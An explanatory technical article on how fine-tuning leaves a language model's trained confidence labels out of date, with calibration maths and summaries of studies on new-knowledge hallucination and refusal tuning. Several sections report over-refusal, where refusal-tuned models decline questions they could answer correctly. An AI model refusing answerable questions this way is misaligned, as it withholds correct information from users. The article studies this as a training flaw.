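# Stale confidence labels: when fine-tuning changes what a language model knows

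## What is a confidence label, and when is it stale?

A confidence label is a number attached to a question in a language model's training data. It records how often the model answered the question correctly, and developers train the model to state that number when asked the question. The aim is for about nine in ten answers to be right when the model states 90% confidence. However, developers usually measure the labels on one version of the model, and training then produces another version, which may get different questions right.

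A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that its numerical weights determine. Ten runs on the same question can therefore give different answers. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually prompts paired with desired responses, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. It can adjust all the weights, or it can leave them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can later switch off.

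Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model states as a number or a phrase. Without special training, it is often close to useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of a set of trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy across ten open models. After training to predict their own accuracy through an added numerical output instead of words, the models reached a correlation of 0.73.

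### Building one label

To label the question "In which year did Johannes Vermeer die?", the developer samples K answers from the model, say ten. A grader, which may be a plain text comparison or a second model, checks each one against the reference answer, 1675. The label is the percentage that match, so seven out of ten gives 70%. The developer then trains the model to write "70" when asked for its confidence on this question.

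Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, followed this recipe with ten worked solutions for each of several hundred school mathematics problems. Their training loss, the error that training reduces, covered only the tokens of the confidence statement, not the reasoning or the answer. Cacioli used a lookup table that avoids absolute certainty, so no correct answers out of ten became 5% and ten out of ten became 95%. As a control, Cacioli also trained on labels shuffled among the questions, and the resulting confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The model therefore learns from the match between label and question, which is lost when a label goes stale.

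The method goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), who drew 30 answers per trivia question in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set held 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", which together act as a label of two thirds. The researchers measured the share of right answers on the pretrained model, then fine-tuned the whole model along with a value head, an extra output that gives the probability of "I know".

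Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in text when answering arithmetic questions. Their labels were coarser, since each was the untuned model's accuracy on a whole type of problem. They pointed out that "10 × 10 = 100" could receive a low label because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. They kept the original answers fixed and scored the tuned model's confidence against those, so the labels could not go out of date.

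*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked the pretrained model each question once and compared its answer with the reference. It then built a training text from the question, the correct answer, and either "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. (Refusal tuning, a close relative, puts "I don't know" in place of the answer.) Each "unsure" example therefore also trained the model on the right answer, and the label became false to the extent that the model learned it.

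### The cost of an outdated label

The initial model is the one on which the developer measured the labels. The updated model is the one users will question, after further training. A model's success rate on a question is its probability of answering correctly under fixed prompting and sampling settings. Let p0 be the initial model's success rate on a given question and p1 the updated model's. The label c estimates p0, but users need p1. Knowledge drift is the change from p0 to p1, up or down, and staleness is the gap between c and p1 that results from this drift.

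The Brier score puts a price on the gap. It is the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Suppose that the updated model states its label c exactly. With probability p1 it is right and pays (1 − c)²; with probability 1 − p1 it is wrong and pays c². The expected score is therefore

p1(1 − c)² + (1 − p1)c² = p1 − 2p1c + c² = (c − p1)² + p1(1 − p1).

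The term p1(1 − p1) is the penalty that no label can avoid when the model answers a question correctly only some of the time. The squared gap is the additional penalty for a wrong label.

Suppose the initial model answered a question correctly one time in five, so c = 0.2, and training raised the success rate to 0.7. The expected Brier score is 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46, compared with 0.21 for an up-to-date label. The scores are the same if the label is 0.8 and the success rate has dropped to 0.3. A model that gave 50% confidence for every answer would score 0.25, so in both cases the outdated label is much worse than no information. Despite their equal scores, the two errors affect users differently, because a label that is too low leads them to discard correct answers and one that is too high leads them to trust wrong ones.

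A gap between c and p1 can also come from sampling noise, because an estimate from ten samples has variance p0(1 − p0)/10. For a question at p0 = 0.5, this adds 0.025 to the expected score even if the model never changes. A training run that leaves one label in ten wrong by 0.5 adds the same amount on average. The noise is smaller when p0 is near 0 or 1, as it is for many questions. Of the 2,000 questions that Cacioli sampled, Gemma got 963 right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times. Labels for such questions are precise when fresh, but they can also become the most inaccurate. If the model goes from never getting a question right to nearly always getting it right, the old label is 5% when about 95% would be correct, and the squared gap is 0.81.

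A rise in the measured Brier score is weaker evidence of staleness than it looks, because p1(1 − p1) changes too. For example, the 2026 paper *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that, in one setting, ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score of a model's stated confidence by 14.7 points. Some of that rise could come from answers becoming less reliable, which would raise the score even if the labels were perfect.

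### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be wrong in its level or in how it ranks answers. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Miscalibration is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores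 1.

A confidence predictor can rank questions well and still assign them inaccurate probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues trained theirs on trivia alone, its ranking was better on arithmetic than on trivia (AUROC 0.928 against 0.864), but its Brier score was worse (0.194 against 0.151). Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data fixed most of the problem, cutting the arithmetic Brier score to 0.042.

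This matters for stale labels because drift can be even or uneven. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.2 to the success rate of every question. The old labels are now all 0.2 too low, so the calibration error is 0.2 and the old labels add 0.04 to each question's Brier score. But they are still in the same order as fresh labels would be, and AUROC depends only on order, so they rank answers just as well. Uneven drift can change the order. If one question's success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while another's falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the old labels rank the two questions in the wrong order.

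An error of level is also much easier to fix, since one correction can serve for many questions. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) relies on this. Its first-stage labels measure how much a model's sampled answers agree with one another, which requires no grading. These labels are too high but correlate strongly with accuracy, and a small set of graded answers is then used to lower them. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar correction before training by replacing each agreement score with the accuracy observed among all questions that share that score.

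Drift in a real model can look fairly even. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to judge, yes or no, whether a model can answer a question, and applied it to successive stages of a model that was learning new facts. AUROC stayed above 0.80 throughout, but the kind of error changed. Early on, the adapter more often rejected questions that the model could answer. Later, on questions outside the training set, it increasingly accepted ones that the model got wrong. This is a favourable case, because they had trained the adapter on many stages of a learning model rather than on a single snapshot.

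The word "calibration" can mislead in this literature. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that fine-tuning worsened calibration in 112 of 216 configurations and improved it in 104, but the paper measures ranking, using scores from token probabilities and agreement between samples rather than anything the model states.

### Three situations in which labels go stale

In joint training, the same run teaches answers and confidence. R-Tuning is an early example, and CalibSFT, from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is a current one. CalibSFT trains confidence on both correct and incorrect responses, but trains reasoning and answers only on the correct ones. The incorrect responses teach the model to express low confidence in its own errors. If the developer fixes the confidence labels before a joint training run, they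 go stale during it, because the training on answers is meant to change the model's success rates.

Cacioli trained jointly too, pairing each label with the model's own most frequent answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on held-out trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Answers that the tuned model gave at 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3%. These errors don't clearly point to stale labels, because they nearly cancel, leaving average confidence at about 50%, almost the same as accuracy. That pattern fits imperfect sorting of new questions into high and low confidence better than it fits general overconfidence. The run was also exploratory and used one model and one random seed.

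In confidence-only training, the developer supervises only the confidence statement, but the answers can change too because the same weights produce both. Jang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on problems of the kind they trained on, and from 41.2% to 56.6% on MATH-500, a harder set not used in training. When they asked for confidence before the reasoning instead of after the answer, accuracy fell below its starting point, and it fell much further when they removed a penalty for departing from the original model. Fu and colleagues trained only the yes/no judgment in seven models. Accuracy changed by zero to three points in six of them, and dropped by 14 points from 20% in the smallest, which has half a billion parameters.

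Using a separate adapter to predict confidence removes the problem. Yax and colleagues computed their labels from the original model and trained an adapter that can only predict confidence. The model cannot answer questions while the adapter is switched on, so answers come from the original weights. p1 therefore equals p0, and the labels stay accurate until someone trains the answering model further.

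A model that already states its confidence is often trained again for some other purpose, such as learning a company's documents. This later fine-tuning uses no confidence labels, but the model's stated confidence still depends on the old ones. Fu and colleagues ran three successive knowledge updates and kept the judgment adapter from the first. Its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.776 to 0.754, while an adapter retrained in each round stayed at about 0.80. The old adapter's confidence scores had therefore become less accurate in their ranking as well as in their overall level.

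Later fine-tuning can also impair how a model states its confidence, even when the underlying labels remain accurate. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a model that largely stopped admitting ignorance after fine-tuning on a question-answering task. Simple classifiers could still use its internal activations to identify questions it couldn't answer, and training restored much of its ability to admit ignorance within 60 steps. Fresh labels would help such a model mainly by restoring this behavior.

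### Three causes of a changed success rate

One cause is a change in how the model answers. The confidence-only training by Jang and colleagues supplied no new mathematics, but after it the average length of Llama's solutions on MATH-500 grew from 417 tokens to 559. On problems of the kind used in training, Llama checked some of its own work in about 20% of outputs, up from under 1.5%.

Prompt formatting can also change a model's accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six instruction-tuned models the same multiple-choice questions with and without the chat template, the markup that presents a prompt as a user's message. The template raised accuracy by 1.1 points on average. A developer who measures labels under one prompt and releases the model under another can therefore create a mismatch without any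 training, so the definition of the success rate fixes the settings.

The other two causes are facts gained and facts lost, and a single fine-tuning run can produce both. When Fu and colleagues used standard fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions, its accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. Labels measured before fine-tuning would on average be too low for the training questions and too high for the held-out ones. Labels can become wrong even when overall accuracy stays the same. If a model learns the answers to ten questions and loses the answers to ten others, its accuracy is unchanged but twenty labels are wrong.

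Accuracy can fall even when the fact is still in the weights. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model answers so that it no longer produces the fact, or made it more likely to invent answers, which training on unfamiliar facts can encourage. Whether the fact is lost or still stored makes no difference to the label, because p1 has fallen either way, but it does affect the remedy. A lost fact has to be taught again, while a better prompt or a little more training may be enough to recover one the model still stores.

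## What does training on unfamiliar facts do to a model's answers?

Fine-tuning data often contain facts that the initial model does not know, because people or other models wrote the answers. Several researchers had conjectured that training a model to give answers it has no basis for might lead it to make up answers to other questions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fine-tuning one model many times on training sets of equal size, varying the share of unknown facts.

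The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. The task was closed-book question answering, which means answering from memory, without consulting documents. The questions, such as "Where was [person] born?", came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from entries in the public database Wikidata.

### Four grades of knowledge

Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model every question using ten prompts, each of which began with four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt they collected 16 random samples and one greedy answer, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and used the results to sort the questions into four categories.

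| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always correct | any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes correct | any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | never correct | sometimes correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
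| Unknown | never correct | never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The categories amount to coarse confidence labels, with Unknown questions at 0% and HighlyKnown ones at or near 100%. Gekhman and colleagues did not train the model to state confidence, but their results show what would have happened to such labels.

The Unknown category was fairly clean with ten prompts, since accuracy on Unknown test questions was at most 3.2% after fine-tuning. With fewer prompts, the category included more questions that the model could answer after fine-tuning. A developer who uses a single prompt to draw all the samples for a label will therefore label some facts 0% even though the model knows them.

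### Slow learning and late damage

Each training set contained 6,142 questions. The model trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and by the end it answered every training question correctly. The training and test questions shared no people, places or answers, so a newly learned fact could not help on the test.

The model learned known examples quickly and unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy was usually best after five to ten epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, a model trained without the unknown examples scored almost the same. Accuracy then fell as the model fitted more of the unknown examples. By epoch 50, models trained on unknown facts did worse than models trained on the same sets with those facts removed, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

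A linear equation describes the relation well. Let K be the number of known training examples that the model has fitted, U the number of unknown ones, and N the size of the training set. Across all epochs and all training sets, the best fit was

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K/N − 8.3 × U/N,

which accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. Fitting an unknown example hurt about as much as fitting a known one helped. For a training set that is half unknown, the last term comes to about 4.2 points once the model has fitted everything. In the actual run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at the end.

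The model also got worse at answering seven kinds of question that were not in the training data, though the coefficients there were smaller (3.2 and −3.0). For instance, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

Accuracy changed much more within individual categories than these averages did. When the training set consisted entirely of Unknown questions, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% by epoch 50. If it had stated 100% confidence on every HighlyKnown question at epoch 50, its Brier score on them would have been 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a model that always states 50%. Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from 52.9% to 36.6%. On WeaklyKnown questions it rose from 6.5% to 12.2%, although the training set contained none of them.

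Success rates also depended on which familiar facts the training set contained. The model correctly answered 60.1% of MaybeKnown test questions after training on HighlyKnown questions alone, and 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown questions alone. Labels in the middle of the scale can therefore go stale even when the training set contains no unfamiliar facts.

Others have found similar effects in open models. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the late decline in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with a fall of about 15 points on facts that the model had known well. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples performed up to 14% worse than those fine-tuned on 240, and performance varied by more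 than 12% depending on how well the model already knew the training facts.

Early stopping avoids most of the damage by leaving the new facts mostly unlearned, so it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them. Early stopping is also hard to apply when one training run covers many tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried refusal tuning on the half-unknown training set, replacing the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered no longer declined late in training, and was 61.8% at both the early stopping point and epoch 50. However, the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions at the early stopping point and 55.6% at epoch 50. Multiplying these rates shows that it correctly answered 36.3% and then 34.4% of all test questions, compared with 43.0% and 38.8%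 for the model trained on the real answers. It probably refused some questions it could have answered correctly.

### Why models imitate their unfamiliar examples

Refusal tuning works because a model carries the response it learned for unfamiliar training questions over to other questions it doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this through the training loss. On a familiar example, the model can reduce its loss by strengthening a link between question and answer that pretraining has already formed. On an unfamiliar example there is little to strengthen. The model can still reduce its loss by learning one response that does as well as possible across all the unfamiliar examples, whatever the question. The researchers call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

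the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target of example i, and L is the training loss. Their hypothesis is that the model falls back on the same guess when a user asks it something unfamiliar.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions with four options, A to D. In the first model's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C. On familiar questions, both models still favored the correct letter.

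Refusals tracked familiarity only when the "I don't know" targets were matched to unfamiliar examples. On trivia questions, a model trained with "I don't know" only on unfamiliar examples refused more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with just as many "I don't know" targets, but they were not matched to familiarity, and its refusals did not track familiarity. Cacioli's shuffled confidence labels failed in the same way.

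The experiment closest to confidence training used a reward model, which scores proposed answers instead of producing them. It was trained to give correct answers a score of 1 and wrong answers a score of 0. Half of the familiar training examples had correct answers. The model's scores for unfamiliar test items moved toward 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples had correct answers and toward 0 when they all had wrong answers, regardless of whether the test answers were correct.

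### What this predicts for confidence labels

If the targets are confidence labels cᵢ and the training loss is squared error, the blind guess is the value c that minimizes Σ(c − cᵢ)², which is the mean label of the unfamiliar examples. If the model instead writes its confidence as text and trains on the usual token loss, it should reproduce the distribution of those labels. For example, if 90% of them are "5" and 10% are "15", it should write "5" about 90% of the time.

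When confidence labels come from the model's own answers, nearly all unfamiliar examples have labels close to zero. The model should then state low confidence on anything it doesn't know. This default can remain correct even after some labels go stale, because it applies to questions that are still unfamiliar.

Labels from another model are riskier. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to judge the facts in biographies and in summaries of film and book plots. One was trained on responses by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. The other was trained on responses by GPT-3.5, which could include true facts that Llama didn't know. Training on GPT-3.5's responses therefore paired high scores with statements unfamiliar to Llama, and the resulting reward model greatly overrated unfamiliar responses. The researchers then used each reward model's scores to train models to generate biographies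 and plot summaries. With the reward model trained on Llama's own responses, 64% of the facts in the biographies were true, compared with 53% with the other. For plots, the figures were 80% and 54%. Confidence labels taken from a more knowledgeable model should likewise teach overconfidence.

Joint training creates a different problem. Once the model has learned the answer to an unknown question, the question is familiar, but its label is still 5%. The training set now contains familiar questions with both high labels (the old facts) and low labels (the new ones). The model may memorize which questions belong to which group and stay underconfident about the new facts, or it may state a confidence in between for both groups and become less confident about the old facts too. Kang and colleagues did not train graded confidence, so their experiments don't show which of these happens. The experiments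 also don't show how models treat partly familiar questions, such as those about half-learned facts.

### Early damage in controlled experiments

Researchers can only estimate which real facts a model already knew. Two studies from 2025 avoided this problem by teaching models about invented people.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a very small model (44 million parameters) on biographies of up to 128,000 invented people. They measured overconfidence from the probabilities the model gave to details such as birthplace. A model that knows nothing about a person should give each birthplace a probability equal to its share of the population. Any loss above that of this ideal guess means misplaced confidence. With 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, the ideal guess gives each one 1% and has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. A model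 that puts 90% on one town chosen at random has an average loss of about 6.8.

On people who were absent from the training data, the model's loss rose above this baseline at about the time it began to learn facts about individuals. Overconfidence about strangers therefore appeared together with knowledge, before any fine-tuning. The probabilities still carried some information, because the model was less confident about strangers than about people it had met in training. (These are token probabilities, not verbalized confidence.)

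Fine-tuning the model on new people made its performance on the old ones collapse within a few hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped performance recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the earlier training data caused no such collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

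Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined how the damage spreads. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the facts about roughly 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those people and tested it on the other half. In each variant, they replaced the training questions on one attribute with questions about the 1,000 people the model hadn't been taught about.

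| Attribute with unknown facts | Accuracy on that attribute, known facts only | Accuracy after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about three points. On a test set of real-world questions, it fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

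Larger models also lost accuracy. After one epoch at a lower learning rate, Qwen3-8B was 81% less accurate on the affected attribute than the same model trained on known facts, and Qwen2.5-32B was 74% less accurate. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with real facts from EntityQuestions, the relative loss was 37%.

The harm depended on what else the training set contained. When it included some known examples of the same attribute, accuracy fell gradually at first and then sharply as unknown facts came to dominate. Without them, even a few unknown facts caused severe damage. A small batch of entirely new material on one topic may therefore do more harm than its size suggests.

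Wording also affected how much performance fell, sometimes more than meaning did. The researchers trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as working out whether someone's birth year is odd, and then tested variants of each task. Performance fell by 25.6% on the original tasks, by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the birth year is even, and by 6.7% on variants with the same meaning but different wording.

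### Where the explanations agree and compete

In these studies, the damage came from learning new facts, since fine-tuning on facts the model already knew caused little or none. The studies differ on when the damage happens. Gekhman and colleagues found a harmless period of roughly 240 to 480 weight updates, during which even the training set made up entirely of Unknown questions did little harm to well-known facts. Zucchet and colleagues saw a collapse over a similar number of steps. Dang and colleagues found that the loss on the affected attribute was already 52% after one epoch and was no larger after twenty.

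One possible reason is that well-established facts are harder to dislodge. PaLM 2-S's pretraining data probably included its HighlyKnown facts many times, whereas Qwen had learned the invented biographies recently. Another is that Dang and colleagues compared each model with one trained to answer the same kind of question from memory, so part of the gap could come from a lack of that training rather than lost knowledge. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and a developer can't assume that stopping early will keep the old labels accurate.

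The cause is also in dispute. Gekhman and colleagues attribute the damage to a learned habit of answering without a basis in knowledge, because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question. The blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe is compatible with this, but it explains errors on questions the model never knew the answer to, not the loss of facts it once had. A general habit also doesn't easily explain why the damage is concentrated on questions about the same attribute and with similar wording.

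Dang and colleagues point to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw information from earlier tokens. As their models learned unknown facts, attention to the person's name in the question fell, and so did accuracy. A penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state reduced the damage. On the real-world questions, however, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to names fell further, so attention to names can't be the full explanation.

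Zucchet and colleagues found that attention changed very little while old knowledge collapsed. They reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention layers, and concluded that new facts mainly corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers, where models store many of their factual associations. Later experiments by Kaplan and colleagues also point to interference as the cause, specifically between facts about similar names. The two findings on attention may conflict less than they seem to, because the model whose attention Zucchet and colleagues measured kept training on biographies in the same format, while Qwen had to learn a new question format, which was more likely to change its attention.

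The competing explanations imply different patterns of error in the old confidence labels. If the model has picked up a general habit of guessing, the labels would be too high across many topics. Interference would instead concentrate the errors on questions that resemble the new facts.

### One run can make labels both too low and too high

Dang and colleagues' models answered about half of the unknown training questions correctly after three epochs and more than 95% after twenty, so a label of 0% on these questions would be much too low. Over the same training, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by about half for known people, and labels from before the drop would be much too high.

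The two errors can cancel out in the average. If 1,000 new facts have labels of 0%, 1,000 old facts have labels of 100%, and the model answers half of each group correctly after training, then average confidence and accuracy are both 50%. The labels no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC and a Brier score of 0.5, even though the matching averages look like perfect calibration.

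Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) observed both changes in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared its answers to 21,036 questions before and after training. In a run with 500 unknown and 500 known facts, the model went from never correct to always correct on 748 questions, and from always correct to never correct on 802. At least 248 of the gains were on questions outside the set of new facts. In 23% of the losses, the model gave an answer that belonged to one of the new facts, which resembles the imitation that Kang and colleagues described.

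Some of the gains involved no new knowledge. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the questions, but after training on ten or more new facts it almost never declined. In the run with 500 unknown facts, 12% of the gains were on questions the original model had declined to answer. A 0% label can therefore mean that the model lacked the fact or only that it declined to answer, and fine-tuning can make the label wrong in either case.

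Nearly all of this evidence comes from short factual questions that models answered from memory, and most of it comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. None of these experiments trained a model to state graded confidence, so the label errors here are inferences from changes in accuracy. Long answers are harder to assess because one label may have to cover both facts the model has just learned and facts it has just lost.

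## How many labels go out of date in one training run, and can they be predicted?

To count stale labels, researchers have to test the model on the same questions before and after training. The most detailed published count comes from work on refusal tuning, where a stale label trains the model to say "I don't know" to a question it can now answer.

### Refusal tuning and over-refusal

Refusal tuning trains a model to give the reference answer to questions the initial model got right and to say "I don't know" to those it got wrong, so the training target is in effect a confidence label with two values. Many papers call this procedure R-Tuning, after the earlier method that added "I am sure" or "I am unsure". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used refusal tuning because it was widely adopted.

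Models trained this way tend to refuse too much. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which refusal tuning cut accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They trace this over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data.

Static conflict arises when two questions have nearly the same internal representation in the model but opposite targets, because the initial model happened to answer one correctly and the other incorrectly. Training then pulls similar inputs toward different responses. This would happen even if the model's knowledge never changed.

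Dynamic conflict is another name for staleness: the refusal targets still describe the initial model.

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, deals with the two conflicts separately. It addresses static conflict by measuring the model's certainty, which doesn't require a reference answer. On multiple-choice questions, certainty is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option. On open questions, it is the average similarity in meaning among ten sampled answers. CRaFT gives priority to known questions with high certainty and unknown questions with low certainty, which leaves fewer near-identical questions with opposite targets.

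### A trial run on familiar questions

Against dynamic conflict, CRaFT fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model to find out which questions are changing. The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the initial model's correctness μ on every question. On multiple-choice questions, μ is the probability that the model gives to the right letter. On open questions, it is the share of ten sampled answers that match the reference.
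2. Fine-tune a copy for three epochs on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers almost perfectly. For multiple choice, this means μ of at least 0.99.
3. Measure the copy on every question and compute the change, Δμ.
4. Among questions with μ below a threshold, keep those with Δμ < 0 as refusal examples and discard the rest, because the model may be learning to answer them. Questions above the threshold stay eligible as examples with their original answers.
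5. Select from both groups by certainty, with four refusals for every answer, and fine-tune the initial model on the result.

The trial uses familiar questions because Zhu and colleagues expect fine-tuning mainly to refine and activate what a model already knows. This design suits refusal tuning, which never trains the model on the answers to its unknown questions. It would work much less well for joint training on new facts, because the trial leaves those facts out and so cannot show what happens when the model learns them. CRaFT also only discards the changing questions and does not give them new labels, as full relabeling would.

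Read literally, step 4 of the published algorithm discards every open question that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, even though these are the clearest cases of ignorance. Such a question has μ = 0, so its Δμ can never be negative. A figure caption in the same paper describes a milder rule that excludes only questions whose correctness rose. The two rules are practically the same on multiple-choice questions, because a probability almost never stays exactly the same.

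### How many questions changed

Zhu and colleagues ran the trial on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with training sets of different sizes. They tested 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and 87,622 from TriviaQA. The last column below is calculated from their totals by subtraction.

| Question set | Trial examples | Questions below 0.5 whose correctness rose | Other questions whose correctness rose |
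|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 200 | 3,318 of 5,175 (64%) | 1,494 of 8,867 (17%) |
| MMLU | 500 | 3,252 (63%) | 2,056 (23%) |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 3,571 (69%) | 1,169 (13%) |
| MMLU | 1,629 | 3,551 (69%) | 838 (9%) |
| TriviaQA | 200 | 5,102 of 42,457 (12%) | 4,086 of 45,165 (9%) |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 5,034 (12%) | 4,154 (9%) |
| TriviaQA | 3,000 | 5,061 (12%) | 4,158 (9%) |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 9,553 (23%) | 1,749 (4%) |

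These figures include any increase, however small, so they don't measure how many labels became wrong. For example, an MMLU question counts as improved if the probability of the right letter rose from 0.02 to 0.03, although the model should refuse to answer at both values. A two-valued label becomes wrong only when a question crosses the threshold, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how many did.

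The MMLU figures may also reflect a change that has little to do with knowledge. Most low probabilities rose, while few of the high ones did. That is what would happen if fine-tuning made the model's choices among the four letters less extreme overall. Where the model had put nearly all its probability on a wrong letter, some would shift to the right one without the model learning anything about the question. (Some high probabilities had almost no room to rise, since 1,629 of them started above 0.99.)

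### Noise that looks like drift

The TriviaQA counts have a different weakness, sampling noise, because they come from comparing two sets of ten random answers per question. If the model's true success rate on a question is 0.5, a measurement from ten answers has a variance of 0.025. The difference between two such measurements has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is √(2 × 0.025), or about 0.22. The measured success rate on such a question therefore typically moves by about 0.2 even when the model has not changed.

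This calculation assumes that answers to the same question are independent. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *When More Sampling Hurts* that if answers have a correlation of ρ, n samples are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, ten samples would be equivalent to about five. However, they measured a correlation near zero among answers to the same problem, which supports the simple calculation.

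Noise alone could produce the TriviaQA counts in three of the four trial runs. If an unchanged model has a 10% success rate on a question, a second set of ten answers will contain more correct ones than the first about 34% of the time. Suppose the model had this success rate on 35% of the low-accuracy questions and never answered the others correctly. About 12% of all the low-accuracy questions would then seem to improve without any training, which matches those three runs. Their counts also hardly changed as the trial set grew from 200 examples to 3,000, which again suggests noise. Measurement noise should be about the same in every run, so the jump to 9,553 questions with 8,000 examples is too large for it to explain. That run probably did raise the success rate on thousands of questions.

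Selecting questions by a low first score adds a bias called regression to the mean. A question with a success rate of 0.5 has a 38% chance of scoring below 0.5 on ten samples. When it does, its first score averages 0.34, but a second measurement of the same model will average 0.5. The apparent gain of 0.16 comes entirely from selecting questions whose first scores were low by chance.

The same bias works in reverse when researchers select questions that a model got right. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Haiku, a small Anthropic model, retried problems it had solved before. With no training in between, it failed 59% of those from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 83% of those from HLE, a very difficult set of academic questions.

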